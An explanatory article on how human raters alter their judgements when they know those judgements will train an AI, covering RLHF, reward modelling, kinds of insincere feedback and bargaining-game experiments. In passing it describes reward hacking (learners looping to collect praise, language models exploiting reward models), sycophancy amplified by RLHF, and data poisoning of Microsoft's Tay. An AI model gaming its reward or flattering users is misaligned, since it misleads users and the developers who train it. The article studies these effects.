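# How people change their feedback when they know it will train an AI

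## How human judgements become training data

Many AI systems learn how to behave partly from human judgements. A person picks the better of two chatbot answers, or presses a thumbs-up button under a single answer, and the developer uses many such choices to adjust the system. The method treats each choice as showing what the person prefers. But someone who knows that a choice will train an AI may also think about what the AI will do afterwards. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) found that people in a bargaining game chose differently when they knew their choices would train an AI. Most of the direct evidence comes from games like this, played for small sums, rather than from people rating chatbot answers.

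### Preference data and the steps of RLHF

A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose choices, ratings or comparisons help to train an AI. Preference data are the records of those judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common forms: a score from 1 to 5 for one answer, a thumbs up or down, and, most often, a scale on which the rater marks which of two answers is better and by how much. Some early projects used an eight-point comparison scale, which had no middle point and so did not allow ties. For training, they kept only which answer the rater preferred.

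In PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is always good to check the latest sources, and the rater preferred that answer. For training, the developer needs only the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, so the training data leaves out the rater's reason. The rater may have cared that the name was right, or may just have liked the longer and more careful reply.

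Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such records into behaviour. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
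2. The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how highly people would rate that answer.
3. The language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

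In the third step, the reward model scored answers in place of the human raters, so their judgements influenced the scores of answers that none of them had seen. Developers know that the reward model is imperfect and that a language model trained too hard against it can learn to exploit its weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract from the training objective a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it cannot separate real preferences in the data from distorted ones.

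InstructGPT succeeded by its own measure, because raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it captured human values in general. These preferences are "stated" because the procedure has access only to what raters report.

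RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. According to Lambert, developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and AI models supply many of the judgements that people once gave. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from the same kind of data but use the comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

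### From choices to rewards

Fitting a reward model means working backwards from choices to scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

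The last expression is the logistic function of the difference. If two answers have equal rewards, it gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) drew that comparison and scaled the method up to modern reinforcement learning. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

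In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. If they choose A in 95 of 100, the best-fitting difference is about 2.9. The amount of disagreement therefore determines how far apart the two rewards are. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged.

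Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of the same pair, so a reward model scores features of the text that recur across many pairs. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues give, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and logistic regression fits the weights using the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. If raters keep choosing the more cautious answer across thousands of unrelated questions, caution gets a positive weight. The model then gives higher scores to cautious answers on questions that nobody has rated.

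### The sincerity assumption

This procedure assumes that a rater's choice shows their own preference plus random noise, which can be called the sincerity assumption. Christiano and colleagues built a version of it into their system by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods typically assume honest feedback and don't account for raters who misreport their preferences to steer the model.

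Random noise does little lasting harm because it averages out as the sample grows. Suppose the true difference in reward between A and B is 1, so that raters choose A 73% of the time. The observed share will typically miss that figure by four or five percentage points in a sample of 100 choices, but by less than half a point in a sample of 10,000. Careless answers are nearly as harmless. If one choice in ten is a coin flip, the share for A falls from 73% to 71%, and a developer who makes no allowance for carelessness will estimate a difference of 0.89 instead of 1. A still comes out ahead, and the answer with the higher reward would do so in any other pair.

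By contrast, a shift that all the raters share can reverse the ranking. Suppose the raters think B is slightly better than A, by 0.3, so that they would choose A 43% of the time if they answered sincerely. If every rater then leans towards A by 0.5, for some reason unrelated to that preference, the reported difference becomes 0.2 in favour of A, and raters choose A 55% of the time. Collecting more data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. Shifts in opposite directions roughly cancel, so it matters whether the cause of a distortion is common to the raters.

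*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper on why chatbots agree too readily with their users, derives the same point formally. It considers the reward a developer would learn from the whole population of raters, without sampling noise. If those raters tend to favour answers that affirm the user's stated view, the learned reward favours agreement too, even with unlimited data.

How well the sincerity assumption holds depends on the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think it is reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which pooling many answers cancels out. They expect this to be true of many judgements of plain quality, but less so of questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support,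 where people often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In experiments on two datasets, one of them PRISM, they removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters should not have moved the average that far if they had added only random error, though some of the movement may have occurred because they also held different views from the rest. The finding concerns people with weak or unstable opinions and is not evidence that anyone was trying to influence a model.

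Research on rater bias has mostly dealt with stable traits, such as background or political outlook. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the idea to changes that working conditions cause within one person. Knowing that one's answers will train an AI is one such condition. Everyone on a rating project is likely to share it, so any effect may well influence many raters in the same direction. Paid raters also work from detailed instructions, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values.

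### Two games for measuring the effect

The sincerity assumption is hard to test on chatbot answers because nobody knows what the sincere rating of a given answer would have been. Experimenters have instead used two simple games from economics, which many earlier studies had tested on people who did not think they were training an AI.

In the Ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and each player cares only about money. The responder should accept any positive amount, even $1, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. A proposer who foresees this should offer the smallest amount possible and keep the rest.

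In practice, human proposers offer around 40% of the total on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%, according to the summary of human results in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). Treiman and colleagues say that responders frequently reject offers below about 30%. Gröndal, Ask and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, put the figure at 40% and add that responders almost always accept fair offers. The figures differ partly because rejection becomes more common as the offer shrinks, with no sharp threshold.

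Two other findings affect how to interpret the experiments with AI. Responders tend to reject fewer offers when they believe a computer made them, although this doesn't hold in every study. They also reject fewer when the sums are large. Polachek and colleagues describe a study in which Andersen and colleagues ran the game with 916 people in Northeast India, for stakes between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. The rejection rate in a game for a few dollars is therefore a poor guide to what people would do with a month's pay.

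In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other, unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, cannot reject the split. A purely self-interested dictator would keep everything, but most give something away. They usually give less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. A proposer may make a generous offer out of concern for the other player or out of fear that a low one will be rejected. A dictator has no rejection to fear, so the difference between the two amounts gives a rough idea of how much of proposers' offers comes from that fear.

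Choices in both games can serve as preference data. A responder offered $2 out of $10 chooses between taking $2 while the other player gets $8 and leaving both with nothing. Rejecting the offer records a preference for the second outcome. Under the sincerity assumption, an AI trained on that rejection should conclude that the responder dislikes the unequal split more than they value the $2.

The motive behind such a choice is harder to determine. Some accounts stress a wish for fair outcomes or for punishing people who take advantage, while others stress anger. Gröndal and colleagues found that among 143 adults who played a deliberately provocative version of the game, measures of anger correlated with aggressive play, which in this game means rejecting offers. An experimenter doesn't have to settle this dispute to measure how people's choices change when they know they are training an AI.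 The experimenter can randomly assign people to two groups, show both the same offers, and tell only one group that its choices will train an AI. Because assignment is random, anger and a taste for fairness will be about equal in both groups.

Comparing rejection rates is useful because a responder who turns down $2 gives up that money. Raters usually lose nothing by marking the worse of two chatbot answers as better, and people lose nothing by telling a survey that AI should be fair. If the informed group rejects more low offers than the other group, its members have given up earnings to do so, which makes the difference harder to attribute to carelessness or idle talk. However, they give up only small amounts in these experiments.

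## Sincere, strategic, teaching and performative feedback

If people who know they are training an AI reject more low offers than others do, we can't tell why from the rejections alone. Some may want the AI to make fairer offers, while others may want to look fair to whoever reads the data.

The same problem arises with chatbots. A rater might compare two answers to a question about a headache. Answer A gives the likely cause in two sentences. Answer B gives the same cause and then advises the reader, at some length, to see a doctor. The rater thinks A is better but might still choose B for several reasons, and the training data would look the same in every case.

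Sincere feedback is the judgement a person would give if it had no effect on any AI and no one were watching. Here that judgement is A. Feedback is strategic when the rater departs from their sincere judgement because of how they expect the feedback to affect the trained system. For example, a rater who owns a clinic might pick B in the hope that chatbots will send her more patients.

Teaching feedback is strategic feedback meant to make the system behave as the rater thinks it should, regardless of who benefits. A rater who has no clinic is teaching if she picks B because she thinks chatbots should be careful about health. Feedback is performative when raters depart from their sincere judgement because of how the feedback makes them look, to others or to themselves. For example, a rater might pick B because a supervisor checks her work and she wants to seem cautious.

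Strategic raters can exaggerate a preference rather than reverse it, by reporting it as stronger or more consistent than it is. For example, a rater who slightly prefers A might mark it "much better" so that her view counts for more.

What counts as sincere also depends on the question. "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer should a chatbot give?" can have different honest answers. If the instructions ask the second question, a rater who picks B out of concern for the public is answering sincerely. The bargaining games avoid most of this ambiguity because a responder decides whether to take a sum of money. Teaching is therefore easier to detect in the games than in chatbot ratings.

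### Three tests

Three questions help separate these kinds of feedback. Would a person's feedback change if the developer discarded the data before training? Would it change if the data still trained the AI but no one could see the feedback? Would it change if only strangers would use the AI? In clear cases, the answers are as follows.

| Kind of feedback | Data thrown away | No one can see it | AI meets only strangers |
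|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Strategic, for the rater's own benefit | Changes | Same answer | Changes |
| Teaching | Changes | Same answer | Same answer |
| Performative, for an audience | Same answer | Changes | Same answer |

The strangers test works only if nothing the AI does to the strangers affects the rater. The clinic owner would keep choosing B even if she never used the chatbot herself, because her future patients are strangers and she profits when it sends them to a doctor.

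Treiman and colleagues told one group of participants that only other participants would encounter the AI they were training. That group still rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI, although some may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

A rater can also perform for herself. She may pick B because it lets her think of herself as someone who looks after other people, even if nobody else sees her answer. Hiding the answer doesn't remove this motive, but throwing the data away might, because a choice with no consequences is weaker proof of good character. The first test therefore can't always separate self-image from teaching. It helps to ask whether she would still pick B if she knew that her one answer could not change what the AI does. She would then have no reason to pick B as a way of teaching, but she might still pick it to protect her self-image.

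### Hard cases

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers, one correct but insulting and the other polite but wrong, and marks down the correct one to "send a message". If she would choose it knowing that the data would never train anything, she thinks it is the better answer and is marking it down to teach the chatbot. If she would mark it down anyway, even with no one watching, she thinks rudeness is worse than error and her rating is sincere. She may also hope that the developer's staff will read her message and correct the chatbot's manners. That is still strategic, because she expects her rating to change the system through them.

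People often think of punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. But a message works only if the receiver can tell what it is about, and a reward model has only the rater's choice to learn from. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of features, and a rater chooses a polite, wrong answer over a rude, correct one to punish rudeness. This raises the weight on politeness, as the rater intended, but it also lowers the weight on correctness. Other comparisons may restore that weight, unless many raters send the same message.

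A rater may also give the answer a decent person would give, such as marking a cruel joke as the worse of two even though she finds it funny. If she would admit in private to liking it, her rating is performative. If she would mark it down even with no audience and no AI to train, it is sincere, because a person's judgement can include standards that go against their first reaction. If she would mark it down in private, but only when her answer trains an AI, she may be teaching or protecting her self-image. The question about whether her answer can make a difference is the best way to find out which.

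Written guidelines further complicate these distinctions. A rater may like chatty answers when her guidelines call for short ones. If she sees her job as judging which answer fits the guidelines, then choosing the short one is sincere. Her choice would pass all three tests, but the developer would learn nothing about her taste from it. If she follows the guidelines only when a supervisor might check, her compliance is performative. If she ignores them because she wants chatbots to be friendlier, she is teaching, against the wishes of the people who pay her.

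The tests can also fail when a rater has more than one motive. Suppose a rater marks down a rude answer both to improve the chatbot and to please her supervisor, and either reason would be enough. She would still mark it down to please her supervisor if the data were thrown away, and to improve the chatbot if her rating were hidden from the supervisor. Each test would therefore make her look sincere. Her own judgement would show only if both reasons were removed at once.

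In experiments, the difference between the answers of informed and uninformed raters, which can be called the awareness effect, combines the effects of two motives. Telling raters about the training gives them a chance to influence the AI, but it may also make them feel watched. An experimenter can estimate each motive's average effect by changing one condition at a time, but cannot tell which raters acted on which motive.

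### Carelessness, disagreement, demand and sabotage

Careless raters have no aim, and their answers only pull a result towards 50%, which gives a rough way to recognise them. Suppose 73% of raters choose A when the data will train an AI, and 60% do when they know it won't. They may have paid less attention because nothing depended on their answers. A fall to 40% would need another explanation, because carelessness alone wouldn't take the result below 50%.

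Honest disagreement is easier to classify. If two raters pick opposite answers because they value different things, both are sincere, since each would keep their answer under all three tests.

Experimenter demand occurs when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. It resembles performative feedback with the researcher as the audience, but a participant may want to help without caring how they look. A researcher can check for it by leading some participants to expect the opposite result. Treiman and colleagues suggest that running their study online may have weakened experimenter demand, though they offer this to explain why participants treated human and AI partners alike.

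Data poisoning is deliberately feeding a system bad data to damage it or to plant a behaviour in it. It is strategic, and it may well survive the strangers test, since a vandal doesn't need to meet the AI to enjoy the result. It differs from teaching because a vandal wouldn't argue that the system ought to behave that way. The best-known example is the Twitter users who trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016. A sincere activist who distorts data for a cause is harder to classify, because he may believe he is teaching the system while its developer considers it poisoning.

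Performative feedback is different from "performative prediction", which means a prediction that changes what it predicts, as when drivers take another road because of a forecast of heavy traffic.

### How people teach with praise and punishment

People can use ratings to teach, just as they have long used feedback to teach children and dogs. Psychologists explain this kind of teaching in two ways. In the first, praise is a reward, and the learner comes to behave well because it tries to get as much reward as possible. In the second, praise signals that an action was right, and the teacher relies on the learner to work out the lesson.

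*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used a task in which the two accounts make different predictions. A virtual dog had to cross a grid of nine tiles to reach a house, staying on a path and out of the garden. The correct route took four steps. After each step, the participant gave feedback on a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

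Someone who uses praise to signal that a step is correct will tend to praise every correct step, and a dog that tries to collect as much praise as possible can exploit this. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every step along the path, in either direction, and 1 for entering the house, which ends the day. The direct route earns 2.5. A dog that first paces back and forth for six steps earns 3 more, and with no time limit it would earn the most by never going in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Trainers who expected the dog to maximize its total praise would avoid creating one, for instance by rewarding only the arrival.

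In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs, and 36 of the people created at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers weighed punishments against rewards using each participant's own view of what a dog would put up with. Fifteen people roughly stuck to praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Sixteen others tended to praise any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. In a second version, 36 of 40 people created a cycle using a scale of physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and 35 of 40 did so using a scale of words.

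The dogs in those experiments did not learn. Ho and colleagues then ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which the feedback trained a real learning algorithm. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, while the other two treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which route the trainer intended. People taught these two the whole task fairly easily. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but often walked up and down it collecting praise instead of entering the house.

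The reward maximisers could learn the task, since simulated trainers who rewarded only the arrival and punished mistakes taught all six algorithms. Yet the human trainers didn't reduce their praise when an algorithm exploited it, even though the instructions tied a bonus to the learner's performance. One of the three studies replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and people taught him in much the same way.

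Trainers also use feedback for purposes that neither account covers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The trainers could send positive or negative messages about the whole situation or about a particular object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated each one as a reward for what had just happened. But 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything with it to praise, so they were presumably telling her what to pick up next.

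On average, 69.8% of each person's messages were positive. Most people sent more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging her, or that they gave up on criticism because she didn't visibly react to it. In either case, the feedback was on average more positive than her performance justified.

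These trainers adapted more than the dog trainers did. Many tried messages about particular objects, noticed that these had no special effect and stopped using them. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the algorithm so that people could guide Sophie's next action, and her learning improved on several measures.

All of these participants were told to teach, and most could watch the learner respond. Chatbot raters usually see finished answers and pick the better one. The studies are therefore good evidence of how people give feedback when they see themselves as teachers, but they can't show how many chatbot raters see themselves that way.

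### When a learner mistakes a lesson for a report of value

A reward model treats feedback as a report of how good an answer is, but teachers often respond to whether the learner has improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. A bad dog walked straight through them, an alright dog avoided them by a slow route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

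Each participant watched a dog make three attempts. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and the third was always alright. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen bad attempts gave the first step of the third attempt an average of 9.8. Those who had seen alright attempts gave it −18.3, and those who had seen good ones gave it −10.8. So people praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. If they had judged only the change, those who had seen good attempts should have given the lowest score. They instead scored the step higher than those who had seen alright attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

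MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a quantity called the advantage describes such feedback well:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner usually does

Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. While the dog usually takes the bad route, a trainer who follows this formula gives the alright route +6 and the good route +10. Once the good route is a habit, the average is 10, so the good route earns 0 and the alright route earns −4. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show in general that praise for an action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, and that a middling action can earn praise early and punishment later.

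Now suppose a learner treats each response as a report of the route's value. It keeps an estimate for every route, moves that estimate halfway towards each new response about that route, and picks the route with the highest estimate.

1. Early in training, it tries both better routes, and the trainer's praise brings its estimates to about 6 for alright and 10 for good.
2. It switches to the good route, which soon becomes its habit.
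3. The trainer, seeing nothing left to correct, stops praising it. The response is now 0.
4. The estimate for the good route falls from 10 to 5. The alright route still stands at 6, so the learner goes back to it.

The trainer never criticised the good route. The learner dropped it because it treated the end of praise as a fall in the route's value. Criticising the alright route may send the learner back to the good one, but the praise will then fade again.

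MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot, using an earlier method called TAMER, which treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, and it moved forward. That reward was so far below the robot's learned estimate for staying still that the estimate dropped below the one for moving. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs.

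Praise fades at different rates. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 41 people trained a dog that was programmed to improve regardless of what they did. On a scale from −1 to 1, their praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but it was still about 0.43 after seven days of perfect performance. Sophie's trainers gave feedback more often as training went on, apparently because they saw that it helped. This measures the frequency of feedback rather than its strength, but it shows that trainers don't always stop giving feedback as a learner improves.

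Chatbot training is less vulnerable to this failure when raters compare two answers side by side, because a shared expectation about the chatbot lowers their opinion of both answers equally and leaves the difference unchanged. A thumbs up or a score out of five doesn't cancel out the expectation in this way, so users who are used to good answers may stop rewarding them, and a developer could mistake that for a drop in quality.

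A learner can avoid this problem if it treats feedback as an instruction to change. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH that works this way. It makes an action more likely after praise, less likely after criticism, and makes no change when the trainer gives no feedback. In the dog example above, it would keep taking the good route when the praise stopped. They compared COACH with TAMER in a simulated grid world, running each combination of method and feedback 99 times. When the feedback measured improvement, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs had still failed to improve after 100 attempts. When the feedback marked each action as right or wrong, TAMER did slightly better. The right method depends on what the trainer means by praise, which a developer may not know in advance.

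In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poor behaviour whether the feedback reports reward, marks actions as right or wrong, or measures improvement. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

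## Ultimatum game experiments on training an AI to be fair

The people who trained virtual dogs and Sophie the robot knew that their task was to teach. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, at Washington University in St. Louis, instead had people play a bargaining game for a little money, and told some of them that an AI would learn from how they played. These players were more like someone who uses a chatbot for their own purposes while its developer collects their ratings. The work grew partly out of Treiman's use of social media, according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a newspaper article that Government Technology republished. She swipes quickly past some videos so that the recommendation algorithm will show her fewer like them.

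### Twenty-four offers in six minutes

For their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues ran two experiments on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played 24 rounds of the Ultimatum game, always as the responder, with $10 to split each time. Half the offers came from an "AI" partner and half from a "human" partner, described as a participant in a separate experiment. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers balanced the amounts across the two kinds of partner. If they spread the amounts evenly, each participant would have seen each amount four times, twice from each kind of partner.

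Each round began with an icon showing which kind of partner was making the offer. The offer then appeared as a line of text, such as "I get $6 and you get $4". Two seconds later, the participant could press one key to accept or another to reject, with no time limit. The session took about six minutes.

The experimenters told the training group in the instructions that their responses would train an AI, and in every round showed them a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group played the same game without this information or the picture. Both groups knew they could return for a follow-up session within the next few weeks.

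Rejecting an offer cost participants very little money. They earned $8.50 an hour plus a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Accepting $3 therefore paid 15 cents if that round was chosen, a 1 in 24 chance. If each amount appeared four times, rejecting every offer of $3 or less would lower the expected bonus by 5 cents, from 17.5 cents to 12.5 cents. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the university's statement about the team's later experiments, describes players who sought fairness even if it cost them "a few bucks", but under the 2023 payment rule the whole bonus could never exceed 30 cents.

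The instructions didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess how a rejection would affect it. Suppose the AI will act as a proposer that tries to keep as much money as possible, and it learns from the data how often people accept each amount. If people accept $4 in 95% of cases, offering $4 earns the AI 0.95 × $6, or $5.70 on average. Offering $2 earns it $8 when someone accepts, so the lower offer earns more on average if people accept it more than about 71% of the time. If enough responders reject $2 to bring acceptance down from 80% to 60%, the AI will switch to offering $4, so rejecting low offers is a sensible way to teach this kind of AI.

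Other kinds of AI would learn different things from the same choices. One that copied the responder would learn to reject low offers, but not what to propose. Treiman and colleagues expect people to change their choices if they know how the AI learns. For instance, they think participants might punish low offers more if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own reward than if they knew it was trying to match people's sense of fairness.

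### More rejection of low offers

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 217 people and removed four who had refreshed the page and landed in both conditions. This left 110 in the training group and 103 in the control group. Following earlier studies, they counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair.

Participants were more likely to accept larger offers. The researchers fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, a regression for yes-or-no choices that allows some people to be more willing to accept than others. The coefficient on the offer was 1.87. If the model used offers in dollars, each extra dollar multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 6.5, enough to raise a 50% chance to 87%.

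The training group accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). The t value is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error. If the information about training made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in a hundred. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they accepted fair offers (t = −0.55, p = 0.58). Another test confirmed that the effect of the information about training depended on whether the offer was fair (F = 8.97, p = 0.003).

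Carelessness can't easily explain this pattern. Careless participants in the training group would have pressed the wrong key on fair offers as well as unfair ones, so they would have accepted fewer fair offers. General irritation with the webcam picture should also have affected responses to both kinds of offer.

Treiman and colleagues do not report the size of the gap in percentage points, but the t value and group sizes can be used to calculate an upper limit. Acceptance rates lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation cannot be much more than 50 points. The observed gap was therefore at most about 18 points, or roughly two of the twelve unfair offers. It was probably smaller, because the standard deviation reaches 50 points only if half the people accept every offer and the other half reject every offer.

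The gap in acceptance rates was about 0.36 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was training an AI would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. Telling people they were training an AI lowered the average, but rates still varied widely within both groups.

The first experiment could not separate generosity from self-interest, because everyone in the training group expected to meet the AI in the follow-up session. The bonus in that session rose to 15% of the earnings from one round, so each extra dollar the AI offered would be worth 15 cents. A participant who gave up 5 cents by refusing every unfair offer would recover it if the AI's average offer rose by about 33 cents. One person's rejections could raise offers that much only if the AI learned from few people, and the instructions also did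 not specify how many people it would learn from.

### Training an AI that only other people would meet

The second experiment added a group of 107 participants who would train an AI that only other participants would face, so they had nothing to gain from making it fairer. Another 127 would train an AI and later face it themselves, and 101 served as controls.

The table gives the results of both experiments. The last column shows each t value for unfair offers converted into standard deviations using the group sizes.

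| Comparison | Unfair offers | Fair offers | Gap on unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training for self vs control | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: training for self vs control | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2: training for others vs control | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Experiment 2: training for self vs for others | t = −0.39, p = 0.69 | t = 1.34, p = 0.18 | 0.05 |

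Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls, and the gaps were larger than in the first experiment. People training for themselves had the same instructions and screens in both experiments, yet their gap from the controls was 0.36 in the first and 0.62 in the second. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large. The average of the two, about 0.5, is a better estimate than either alone.

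Unlike in the first experiment, the training groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the controls did. Treiman and colleagues trace this to offers of $4, since the groups did not differ on $5 or $6. A $4 offer is 40% of the total, about what human proposers typically give, and the researchers had classed it as fair in advance. Some participants who were training an AI seem to have held it to a higher standard than the researchers did, closer to an equal split, which is consistent with a wish for fairness. The first experiment found no such difference at $4, so this result is less secure than the gap on low offers.

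The comparison between the two training groups is the most informative about motive. If people rejected low offers mainly to get better offers later, those who would never meet the AI should have rejected fewer. The groups showed no detectable difference, though the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in one direction. Even a difference that large would be only about half the effect of training itself, so personal gain is unlikely to account for most of the shift.

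However, the two groups may have had similar rejection rates for different reasons. Some people training the AI for themselves may have wanted better offers, while those training it for others may have wanted to help. Participants may also have paid little attention to who would face the AI. Both groups saw the same webcam and the same words on every round, and they learned who would face the AI only from the instructions at the start. A participant who skimmed those instructions would still have known about the training.

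Treiman and colleagues conclude that people have an intrinsic motivation to make AI fair. Participants' choices fit that reading, but the experiments didn't measure motives directly. According to the university's statement on the later work, the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. The statement also describes the result in two incompatible ways. Its opening sentence says participants adjusted their behaviour "to appear more fair and just", which would be performative feedback, while Treiman describes a motivation to train AI for fairness, which would be teaching. Kool, more cautiously, suggests in the same statement that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

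Neither experiment found a significant difference in how participants treated human and AI partners. In the first experiment, the regression came close (p = 0.051), but a second test of the same question did not (p = 0.18). In the second experiment, neither test came close (p = 0.52 and p = 0.91). Treiman and colleagues point out that in some of the laboratory studies that did find a difference, participants faced a real person. Their own participants saw only an outline of a head, which may not have provoked much anger at a stingy human.

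They also limit their claim to situations that resemble this game. Fairness is easy to recognise when two people split $10, but much harder to define when a hospital allocates kidneys, one of their examples, because people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. Raters of chatbot answers often have the same kind of disagreement, so they may push the model in different directions even if they are just as keen to teach it.

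### The five experiments of 2024

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five ultimatum game experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In all five, people who believed they were training an AI proposer shifted their behaviour towards fairness, whether or not they could benefit directly. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. The team varied the conditions to rule out particular explanations.

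In two of the experiments, people trained an AI either for themselves or for someone else. In another, the researchers removed the webcam icon to test whether people rejected low offers because they felt watched. People in the training group still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology. So the icon can't be the only cause of the effect.

The change did not remove every feeling of being observed, because people who know that an AI will learn from their choices also know that those choices are being recorded, with or without a picture of a camera. But the controls were also observed, since the researchers would see their answers. If being observed matters here, it must be because of something specific to being observed by or for an AI.

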